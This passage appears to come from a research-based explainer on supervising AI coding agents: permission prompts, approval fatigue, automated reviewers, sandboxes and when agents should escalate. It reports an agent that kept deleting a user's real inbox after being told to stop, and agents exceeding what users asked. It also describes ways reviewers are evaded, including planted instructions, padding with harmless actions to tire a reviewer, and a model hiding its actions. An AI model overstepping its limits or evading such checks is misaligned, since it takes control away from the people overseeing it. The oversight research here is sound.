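People did considerably better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan recruited people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. In one group, 34 participants had to approve or refuse each of the assistant's 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The participants blocked 59.6% of those seven and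 approved 94.1% of the actions that the tasks required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. The share blocked rises to 68% without a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome.

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount or recipient. There were only 18, and more than a third concerned an action nobody had requested, so participants had reason to keep reading. The participants' results suggest that the 13.6% figure depends heavily on the kind of prompt and how often a bad one appears, and is not a general limit on what people can notice.

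Anthropic's study is fairly strong evidence about attention. When technical prompts arrive in a stream and nearly all are harmless, most people will approve a clearly dangerous one, and they probably get worse at catching dangerous prompts as the stream goes on. The approval rate could be quite different among developers protecting their own code.

The case for the product is weaker, because the study compares the automated reviewer with people who mostly were not reading the prompts. Anthropic's earlier post acknowledged that switching to the reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It also had a commercial reason to want this result. It published the study in the announcement that made automated review the default, and its *Running auto mode in production*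 promotes how Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. The announcement does not include the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how dangerous they looked. Less than three weeks later, Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) described an outside researcher's attack that often got past the reviewer.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with automated review in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to such analysis. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action that scored seven or more for harm and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those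 with automated review. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If, for example, the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, serious unrequested harm would have occurred in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 automated ones, reversing the ranking. Anthropic doesn't report the flagging rates or the number of sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the kind of work they gave the agent.

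The comparison is even weaker evidence about how much attention people pay to prompts. In a session with manual approval, an allow-rule can still let through commands that nobody saw. Automated review suspends the broadest of those rules. The extra harm in manual sessions could therefore come from rules people wrote weeks earlier, from prompts they approved without reading, or from both. The cause may not matter to a company choosing between the two modes, but if the rules caused the harm, better prompts would do little to reduce it.

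### Experienced users approve in bulk and interrupt more

People can supervise an agent without approving each action, for example by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code usage data for signs of this. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops.

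Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users move from approving actions to actively monitoring them. The data fit that account, but Anthropic also mentions other explanations. New users had to approve actions by default at the time, so some of the change may be people finding the setting they prefer. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more guidance. And someone who approves each step can redirect the agent by refusing a prompt, so they need to interrupt less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as slight, and even experienced users interrupt only about 9% of turns.

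People seem to interrupt agents mostly to steer the work. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include stopping a dangerous action, although some corrections may have prevented harm.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that few of the 17 developers interviewed monitored their agents closely. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative and relied instead on signs such as an unusually long run. At the time of the interviews, in mid-2025, they were giving agents small tasks that finished quickly. Longer tasks make monitoring more useful but harder to sustain. Being able to interrupt an agent is no safeguard while the supervisor is in a meeting. An agent with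 full automatic approval can delete customer records before the supervisor next checks their phone.

### What practitioners say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one of the answers below.

| How respondents handle permission requests | Share |
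|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more closely | 63.6% |

These are people's own accounts, and the researchers suspect that they understate the share who have become less careful. The respondents were also volunteers, some from online communities about AI agents, so they may have had stronger views on permissions than most people. Still, their answers help explain why people approve requests. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" as similar requests kept coming. Another said that reading and approving each one was exhausting. A third often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline.

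A larger survey suggests that developers who review their agents' code carefully do not necessarily take the same care when approving their agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Developers can inspect code after the agent has finished, but to answer a permission prompt they must predict an action's effects before it happens, often in the middle of other work.

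### Habit or reasonable trust

High approval rates could mean that people have stopped thinking about the requests, or that they have correctly learned that nearly all requests are safe. There is good evidence for the second explanation. Of almost a million actions that Anthropic sampled from agents its customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Salerno and colleagues' respondents also report saving their attention for deletions and surprises, which is sensible when time is short. Wu and colleagues note that approving a familiar or low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, and they do not count it as a mistake.

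But this policy only works if people recognize risky requests when they appear, and most of Anthropic's testers did not. Wu and colleagues' respondents varied their scrutiny only slightly. 36% often approved internet access or connections to outside services without close review, and 21% did the same for requests to read passwords or other sensitive files. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A survey cannot show what caused the difference, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people adjust their trust to the risk.

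The difference between the two explanations also matters less than it seems to. A lead who approves a command because such commands are nearly always safe would also approve an unsafe one, so the approval is not a real decision even if the trust behind it is well founded. If a developer answers 100 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, the developer will see 22 dangerous prompts in a working year of 220 days. At the testers' catch rate, the developer would approve 19 of them, so the prompts would prevent only three accidents, even though trust would have been justified on nearly every day of the year.

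If past approvals express trust, a tool could learn from them and stop asking. Salerno and colleagues warn against this, because repeated approval may come from fatigue or a deadline and be poor evidence of what the person wants. Someone who writes a broad allow-rule may likewise have wanted to stop the interruptions, without considering everything a Python program can do.

### Why plans draw more objections

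Users reject plans 13 times as often as they reject single actions. Some of this gap has little to do with attention. Rejecting a plan usually means asking for changes before work starts, whereas rejecting an action interrupts the agent mid-task. A plan also gives users more to object to, since it can be safe and still not be what they wanted. People who ask for a plan probably intend to read it. In *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), some of the 10 practitioners interviewed skipped planning for small changes because it slowed them down. The 39% rejection rate for plans therefore doesn't measure how often users catch flawed plans, and nobody knows how many flawed plans they approve.

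Still, plans probably get more thought, because they cover what users care about most. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked for. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan shows the agent's direction in ordinary language, while the user still remembers what they wanted. A permission prompt often shows a command, and the user has to work out its effects.

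Developers also benefit sooner from reading a plan than from reading a permission prompt. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers put effort into planning to save themselves review and repairs later. Correcting a misunderstanding in a plan can spare a developer an afternoon of rework, while reading a permission prompt usually only confirms that the command was harmless.

Approving plans can become routine too. Six of Felder and colleagues' interviewees skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or just approved them, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. They often expected to check the result later or to be able to undo it. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Another had answered so many confirmation requests that "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" became a habit, and no longer discussed the plan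 with the agent. Felder and colleagues also cite HULA, a programming tool that requires engineers to approve a plan before coding begins. Its users approved 82% of plans. People may object less when every task comes with a plan, though the tools and users also differ in other ways.

Even a careful reader can judge only what the plan contains. The people Felder and colleagues interviewed often checked whether the agent had understood the request, not whether its approach would work. One described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's documentation. The plan to delete inactive customers has the same weakness if the agent hasn't yet found the support contracts.

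## How current tools decide what reaches the supervisor

An agent can take thousands of actions during a job, far more than a part-time supervisor could judge. Current coding agents therefore use up to three filters. A sandbox lets the agent act without asking inside a technical boundary. Standing rules specify which commands the software allows, forbids or asks about. An automated reviewer then judges most of the remaining actions, and the supervisor sees only the few that are left.

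### One command on its way to the supervisor

Suppose the lead has approved the plan for the inactive customers. Late in the evening, the agent is ready to run the command that deletes 12,000 records, including those of the 300 paying customers.

Codex first restricts the agent with a sandbox. By default, the agent can read files, edit those in its working folder and run commands on the local machine, but it can't use the network. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex enforces limits like these on macOS, Linux and Windows. The limits apply whatever the model tries to do, and the sandbox can contain a command even if nobody understands it. But the live database is on another machine, so the agent can't finish this job from inside the sandbox. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs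 the network breaks the isolation.

Standing rules are usually based on the wording of a command. OpenAI (2026) lets its staff's agents look up code changes on GitHub and inspect running systems without approval, while other rules can block specific dangerous commands or require approval for them. A similar list for websites lets the agents reach some domains freely, blocks pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Administrators can set limits that individual users cannot override.

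Rules are predictable, but they match a command's wording, which is a poor guide to its effect. If the lead wanted to stop prompts about harmless queries and allowed every command that starts with the database program's name, that rule could also let the deletion through, because it starts the same way. Claude Code suspends the broadest allow-rules during automated review, but Anthropic acknowledges that any list of dangerous rules will be incomplete. Deny rules are more dependable because they apply in every mode. Engineers at Nuro, for example, forbid recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it.

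If no rule decides an action, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in its project folder, where version control makes changes easy to inspect. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer. According to Anthropic, the reviewer's default block list includes changing live systems, mass-deleting data in cloud storage and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The reviewer can allow such an action if the user clearly asked for it.

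The customer-records job is hard to judge because the lead did ask for a deletion. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" of some code, and the agent tries to delete a batch of them from the shared server. The reviewer should block this, because the request was vague and the user may have meant only the local copies. "Clear out the inactive customer records" is about as vague, so the reviewer might block that deletion too. But it might also allow it, because in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger and wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

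### What the reviewer has to go on

Claude Code sends its reviewer the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. The agent therefore cannot argue for its own commands, and hostile text on a web page it has read cannot influence the reviewer directly. When Anthropic tried including this material, the reviewer got worse at catching actions that went too far.

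If the agent in the customer-records job looked up the 300 support contracts an hour ago, Claude Code strips out the result of that query. The reviewer can work out that the command deletes customers, but not that some of them still pay.

The Codex reviewer has more to go on. As OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains, it receives a condensed transcript that includes relevant results, though not the agent's private reasoning, and it occasionally looks something up for itself. The reviewer in Cursor, another coding tool, can open files in the project, for instance to read a script before the agent runs it. Either might have a better chance of noticing the contracts. The drawback is that files and results can contain text that an attacker planted. (Cursor became Grok Build at the end of November 2026 but kept its agent harness, as Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports.)

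| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default? | Yes, in interactive sessions | No, the user reviews requests | Yes, for new users |
| What skips the reviewer | Actions covered by a rule, reading, edits in the project folder | Whatever the sandbox or a rule allows | Calls on the allowlist, commands that can run in the sandbox |
| What the reviewer has | User's messages and most actions, without results | Condensed transcript with relevant results | The action in context, and project files if needed |
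| After a block | The agent gets a reason and looks for another way | The agent must find a safer way or ask the user | The agent tries another way or asks the user |
| Limit on repeated blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session, then manual prompts | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, then the agent's turn ends | None stated |

The reviewers also use different models. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, Cursor uses small, fast ones. OpenAI found that more powerful models were better at identifying both risks and what the user wanted. Cursor users can add instructions in plain English, such as sending every command for Amazon's cloud service to a person first. However, these instructions only influence the reviewer's decisions, and Cursor calls its approval modes best-effort guardrails, not a hard security boundary.

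A boundary stated in the conversation has a similar weakness in Claude Code. If the lead writes "don't delete anything until I've seen the list", the reviewer should block deletions until the lead lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides that the condition is met. But the reviewer looks for the instruction in the conversation each time, and the software may lose it when condensing a long session. This could happen during an overnight job, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

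Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the user's instructions depend on them, so a lead who wants the agent to ask what "inactive" means should say so at the start.

### What happens after a block

Most blocks never reach the supervisor. In all three tools, the agent is told why it was blocked and can try something else. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor did not want its reviewer to become another source of approval prompts. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Codex tells a blocked agent not to use a workaround to reach the same outcome.

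Claude Code notifies the person and keeps a list of recently blocked actions, where the person can approve one for another try. The person can also grant permission in the conversation, but has to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "You can delete them" would not be enough. This requirement is useful because someone who has to spell out what the agent may destroy is at least likely to think about it.

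The return to manual prompts after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, works less well. The limit is meant to stop an agent that keeps attempting something the user would not want. But Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems, so many of these stops will be false alarms, and users may learn to expect that. Approving the prompted action also turns automated review back on, so the quickest way for the lead to end the interruptions is to approve an action the reviewer has just blocked. If the agent is running unattended, the blocked action does not run and Claude continues with the rest of the job.

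Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon, treats doubtful cases differently. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes a reviewer that approves routine actions, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the person when it isn't sure. That should bring the person in before the agent has tried several workarounds. How well it works depends on whether the reviewer recognises doubtful cases, since it may confidently mistake a vague request for consent and not ask.

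### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of how the filters work inside OpenAI.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer denied, agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer denied, agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |
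| Total | 10,000 |

With manual approval, all 720 actions outside the sandbox would have interrupted somebody, taking six hours at 30 seconds each. With Auto-review, the user could spend five minutes on each of the three stops and finish in 15 minutes. The exact proportions depend on the work and on how a team sets up its sandbox. The sandbox removes far more requests than the reviewer does, and OpenAI advises teams that get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox boundary first.

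The snapshot does not show whether the reviewer made the right decisions. The reviewer approved 99% of the actions it saw, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve, and a person who approved that many might seem to be acting out of habit. Suppose eight of the 720 actions were unsound. A reviewer that caught 90% of them would deny seven, the number denied in the snapshot, and let one through. A supervisor who caught 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, would let seven through. But there would also be seven denials if 14 actions were unsound and the reviewer caught half, or if all seven denials were mistakes.

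OpenAI therefore tested the reviewer on cases it knew to be unsound, most of them synthetic because dangerous actions are rare in ordinary work.

| Test of the Codex reviewer | Missed |
|---|---|
| The agent goes further than the user wanted | 9.7% |
| An attacker's planted instructions lead the agent to run hostile code or send data out | 0.7% |
| The same, with destructive deletions and data tampering included | 9.8% |
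| A harder test, in which blocking any action in the session counts | 3.9% |

The two lines on planted instructions differ a lot. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. The first line is most relevant to the customer records, where the danger comes from an agent trying to be helpful.

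OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security. During its tests, people and automated attackers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have stopped. The reviewer also offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides what it is doing. Such a model could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place. OpenAI recommends separate monitoring for those risks.

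Anthropic's figures show the downside of a low interruption rate. In an early version of auto mode, the reviewer ran a quick filter on every action that reached it, then a slower check on whatever the filter flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real cases of overreach missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

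Over 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage would reduce mistaken blocks from 850 to 40, but the share of overreach that got through more than doubled in Anthropic's small sample of real cases. Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer, and reports that the share of synthetic attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7% after work with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version caught.

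These rates can't be used to rank the products, because each company wrote its own tests. Anthropic commissioned one direct comparison, in which Trajectory Labs planted hostile instructions in material that the agents read. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, and 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But attacks on Claude models with no reviewer succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the result reflects the models more than their reviewers. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures.

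### Agents that are always on

Automated review is spreading from programming tools to consumer products. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. OpenAI has been more cautious, and Codex sends approval prompts to the user by default. The ChatGPT desktop app offers automated review as "Approve for me", but OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* notes that it does not replace every prompt. Before ChatGPT acts through a connected app, it may show a card that describes the action and lets the user decline it or allow it once. Users can set different permissions for different accounts with the same app, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*.

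Some agents run permanently, with no session for a person to watch. For these agents, such as the open-source OpenClaw, OpenAI combines the Codex sandbox and automated review with agent identities and monitoring. Cursor's cloud agents each run on their own machine and never ask the user to approve an action, so the supervisor may have nothing to judge until the work is finished.

Yan describes a case with no such boundary. A safety researcher had told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. No software enforced her instruction to confirm, so following it was left to the model.

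### Three ways for ordinary users to supervise an agent

People who don't write software can't be expected to write rules about shell commands, but they might manage rules about consequences, such as spending money. Yan tested this idea in August 2026 in the simulated-day experiment, whose 113 participants came from outside the software industry and took about 11 minutes on average. The assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up afterwards, and seven of its 18 actions went beyond those tasks.

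One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an automated reviewer let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that nobody had requested. Participants in the third group first chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. All other actions ran automatically.

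| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Rules written by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, about 20 percentage points fewer than people who were asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked about 14.5 points fewer than the automated-review group, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the necessary actions go ahead.

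Participants left most decisions for later, setting 114 of the 140 rules (81%) to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". When the assistant then asked, they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a participant's approval and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. An "ask" rule postpones the decision to a moment when the person may be more inclined to agree, so it may be less cautious than it seems. Before the simulated day began, participants had also said how they would want the assistant to handle examples of these actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" for an action later received a request for it under an "ask" rule, and participants approved 24 of those requests.

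The higher approval rate is partly due to who received requests. People who chose "never" for private information were not asked for permission to read it, so those who were asked were probably more permissive to begin with. This does not explain the whole difference. Even if every action stopped by a "never" rule counts as a refusal and every action run by an "allow" rule as an approval, the group with rules let through 60% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not ask for their reasons.

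Participants felt equally in control in all three groups, so a company could not have learned which design protected people best by asking users whether they felt in control.

Assignment to groups was only partly random, because Yan later recruited more people for the rules group alone, which was too small. Among the first 100 people, before the extra recruitment, the share of unrequested actions blocked was 25 percentage points lower in the rules group than in the group asked to approve each action. The result therefore does not depend on the later recruits, but the rules group had only 16 people at that stage. The rules were also broad, and nothing real was at stake. Yan suggests that narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one particular person, could work better. For private information, though, even a broad "never" rule would have stopped two unrequested actions and no necessary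 ones, yet only 10 of 35 participants chose it.

### Why people caught more than Anthropic's testers

The participants who approved each action caught 59.6% of the unsound ones, and Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%. Fatigue can't explain much of this gap. The participants had little time to tire of requests in a session with only 18 of them, but the testers caught only about 17% even early in their sessions.

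Unsound requests were also far more common in Yan's experiment than in real work, which may have kept people reading. The automated-review group provides a partial test of this, because seven of its ten requests were unsound, yet its participants caught no more of them than the group with seven out of 18. Frequency may still matter a great deal when unsound requests are as rare as in real work.

The plain wording probably mattered a good deal, because anyone who remembers the task can tell that "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" wasn't part of it. Yan also told participants that their job was to make decisions, as if supervising a new assistant, whereas the testers believed they were in a coding study. Before the simulated day, Yan's participants had answered questions about an assistant that bought, deleted or read things without being asked, which may have alerted them to that problem.

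Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But the comparison suggests that a team could get much better answers from the same people by rewording the requests and briefly making the decision their main task.

### Does automated review free people's attention?

The argument for automated review is that it can handle the harmless commands that take up most of a supervisor's limited attention, so the supervisor can concentrate on the few decisions that matter. Anthropic describes two engineers who work this way. One, at the payroll company Gusto, uses auto mode for routine work but checks every action by hand when the agent touches live systems. The other, at Nuro, does the same before the agent comments on a colleague's code. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they show only that the approach is possible.

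A supervisor who uses the time saved on one agent to start three more may have no more attention for each decision than before. The Nuro engineer usually has three or four sessions running at once and checks on them when necessary.

Yan's experiment gives the argument little support. The automated reviewer removed eight harmless requests and none of the unsound ones, which is as good as a filter can get. Yet participants who saw only the remaining requests blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no more than those who saw every request. They spent longer on each request, about 12 seconds compared with 8, perhaps because a larger share of their requests were doubtful. The experiment was too short to tire the participants, so it could not show the benefit that automated review should bring after weeks of prompts.

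The objection to automated review is that it leaves people with rarer and harder decisions. In OpenAI's snapshot, the user sees only the hard cases, where the reviewer has denied an action and the agent has found no safer way. On average, more than 3,000 actions pass between these cases. Manual approval would have meant 720 tedious prompts, but they would have given an attentive user some idea of what the agent was doing. A lead who gets the first message about an overnight job at 9:55 in the morning has to work out what the agent has been doing before judging the request.

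The lead can't easily check the reviewer either, because they can't judge the 713 approvals from the three stops. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities for AI safety. They warn that as AI developers hand more of their internal oversight to AI, people may struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

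The objection is a weak reason to go back to approving everything by hand, because most people catch so few unsound routine commands that a reviewer that misses one in ten is a large improvement. It is a stronger reason to keep certain decisions away from the reviewer. No model can judge whether the company is willing to lose 300 paying customers' records without the information that they are among the 12,000, and a broad instruction from the lead may look like consent. An explicit "ask" rule for deletions from the live database would remove that uncertainty, since Claude Code still prompts the person for such rules in auto mode. The lead would get perhaps one more request a night. The lead could still approve it without thinking, as Yan's participants often did, so the request has to mention the support contracts.

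## Choosing which decisions to escalate and when

Rules and automated reviewers stop some actions whatever the agent intends, but the agent still has to judge when something needs a person. For example, it may have to decide whether to ask what "inactive" means or pick a definition and carry on. Always asking uses up the lead's attention, but if the agent never asks, the lead finds out about mistakes only afterwards. The standard way to decide is to compare the expected loss from asking with the expected loss from going ahead without asking.

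### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the agent is wrong if it acts alone, and L the cost of the mistake. Let c be the attention cost of asking, meaning what a handoff takes from the supervisor in time, effort and interruption. Acting alone costs pL on average. Asking costs c, if the person always answers correctly. The agent should therefore escalate when

pL > c, or equivalently p > c ÷ L

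*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the same rule in terms of confidence: the agent should act only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − c/L. The expected cost rises as the agent's estimate of that chance becomes less accurate, and an overconfident agent can ask too rarely even when it follows the rule exactly.

Suppose the agent is 95% sure that "inactive" means no purchases for two years. Asking would take five minutes of the lead's time, including the time to remember what the job was. If the agent has made a backup and a wrong deletion would take an hour to reverse, the expected repair time from acting alone is three minutes, so the agent should go ahead. Without a backup, the repair might take 40 hours. The expected repair time is then two hours, so the agent should ask. To act alone, the agent needs to be about 92% sure with the backup and 99.8% sure without it.

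Reversibility changes L, and the agent can often make an action more reversible by backing up the records first or moving them to a separate table instead of deleting them. But a backup only helps if somebody notices the mistake in time. If the company erases backups after 30 days and the first customer complains after six weeks, the records can't be recovered. Some actions can't be undone at all, such as sending an email to 12,000 customers.

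### What only the person knows

A question is worth asking only if some possible answer would change what the agent does. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the agent estimate how much better it could do with the answer, then ask the question when that gain exceeds the user's effort in answering. The method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives in tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping.

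For example, the agent might estimate a 70% chance that "inactive" means no purchases and a 30% chance that it means no logins. If a wrong guess leads to an hour of rework, the answer saves 18 minutes on average, which justifies a five-minute question. But if both definitions select the same customers, the answer saves no time. The agent can check this with a query before asking.

Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to escalate. The agent may not know which of two database commands will run faster, but it can test both, and the lead probably doesn't know either. It also shouldn't ask how many inactive customers have support contracts, since it can count them. But if nobody has written down whether the company would accept losing those customers' records, the agent can't look that up and should ask the lead.

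The person may also be wrong. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) includes the helper's reliability in the rule. If the helper is right with probability q, an agent that has finished its own work should hand over the decision when its confidence is below q − c/L. Shaikh's helper is a stronger AI model, but the same calculation applies to a person. If the lead would answer correctly 90% of the time, an agent that is 95% sure should use its own answer, however high the stakes.

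That applies when the person's answer replaces the agent's. An approval request adds a check to the agent's own judgement, and even a weak check can be worth having. If the supervisor catches a share r of unsound requests and rarely refuses sound ones, asking pays when

rpL > c

In the deletion without a backup, the expected loss, pL, was two hours. A supervisor with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers would save about 16 minutes of that on average, more than the five minutes the request takes. By this rule the agent was right to ask, but the lead's approval would have done little to make the deletion safe, because more than an hour and 40 minutes of expected loss would remain.

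### Doing nothing, asking or acting

Weighing an interruption against a mistake is a much older idea than today's agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment, then chose whichever of doing nothing, asking or going ahead had the highest expected value. This produces two probability thresholds, one above which the program asks instead of doing nothing, and a higher one above which it goes ahead without asking.

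Suppose the agent in the customer-records job comes across duplicate records, which nobody has asked it to merge. Merging them would save the lead 20 minutes if the lead wants them merged, but would take an hour to undo if not. Asking takes five minutes. The agent should leave the records alone if the chance that the lead wants them merged is below 25%, merge them if it is above 92%, and ask if it is in between.

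Horvitz noted that the thresholds should depend on the user's attention, because an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. LookOut could also do less when its confidence was lower. If it could not determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the right week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, an agent that is uncertain which customers to delete can list the candidates instead.

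LookOut used costs set by its designers or users. In research on learning to defer, a system made up of a model and a gate learns from examples instead. The gate sends each case to either the model or a human expert, and training penalises the system whenever the one it chose gets the case wrong. The gate can therefore learn that the expert is better at some kinds of case, even where the model is confident.

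Most of these methods treat the expert's accuracy as constant, as Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. The gate would send the last case of a long day to the expert as readily as the first. They mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when a typical workload is 50.

### When the reviewer gets tired

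Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a person who reviews an agent's actions and is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of C requests, then gets steadily worse:

reliability at request n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer catches any dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one falls to 50% by request 50 and stays at 20% from request 65 onwards.

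Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, one of which, at a random place in the sequence, is dangerous. If the reviewer sees all 100, the average reliability is (25 + 23.6 + 7) ÷ 100, or about 56%. The three terms cover the first 25 requests, which are within the reviewer's capacity, the next 40, over which reliability falls, and the last 35, where it stays at its floor.

| What the reviewer sees | Dangerous action is included | Reviewer catches it if included | Caught overall |
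|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 actions | 100% | 56% | 56% |
| The 25 riskiest, chosen by a good filter | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 25 chosen at random | 25% | 100% | 25% |

The shorter list is safer than having a tired reviewer see everything, as long as the filter includes the dangerous action more than 56% of the time. Sorting also helps. If the same reviewer saw all 100 requests, riskiest first, they would catch the dangerous one about 94% of the time, because it would usually come up while they were fresh. But they would have to read 75 more requests than on the shorter list to gain four percentage points, and an agent can sort its requests only if they can wait.

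Extra requests also tire the reviewer. Beyond the reviewer's capacity, each one lowers reliability by two percentage points on every request that follows, until reliability reaches its floor. Suppose 20 more requests are due that day, each with a 5% chance of being dangerous. One extra request would then cause an average of 0.02 more misses (20 × 5% × 2%). If all the dangers are equally serious, escalating an action that is less than 2% likely to be dangerous does more harm than good, even if the request takes no time to read.

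Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions chosen to be difficult. Two thirds needed approval or should have been blocked. Fixed rules and an AI model together scored the risk of each action, and Turan varied how many of the riskiest actions went to the simulated reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through if all were escalated |
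|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could also exploit the tired reviewer by burying a malicious action among harmless ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25, a cautious policy that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack through 40% of the time after the attacker added 50 harmless actions. A policy that escalated 26% of routine actions stopped every attack until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions, but after 250 it did no better than the cautious policy.

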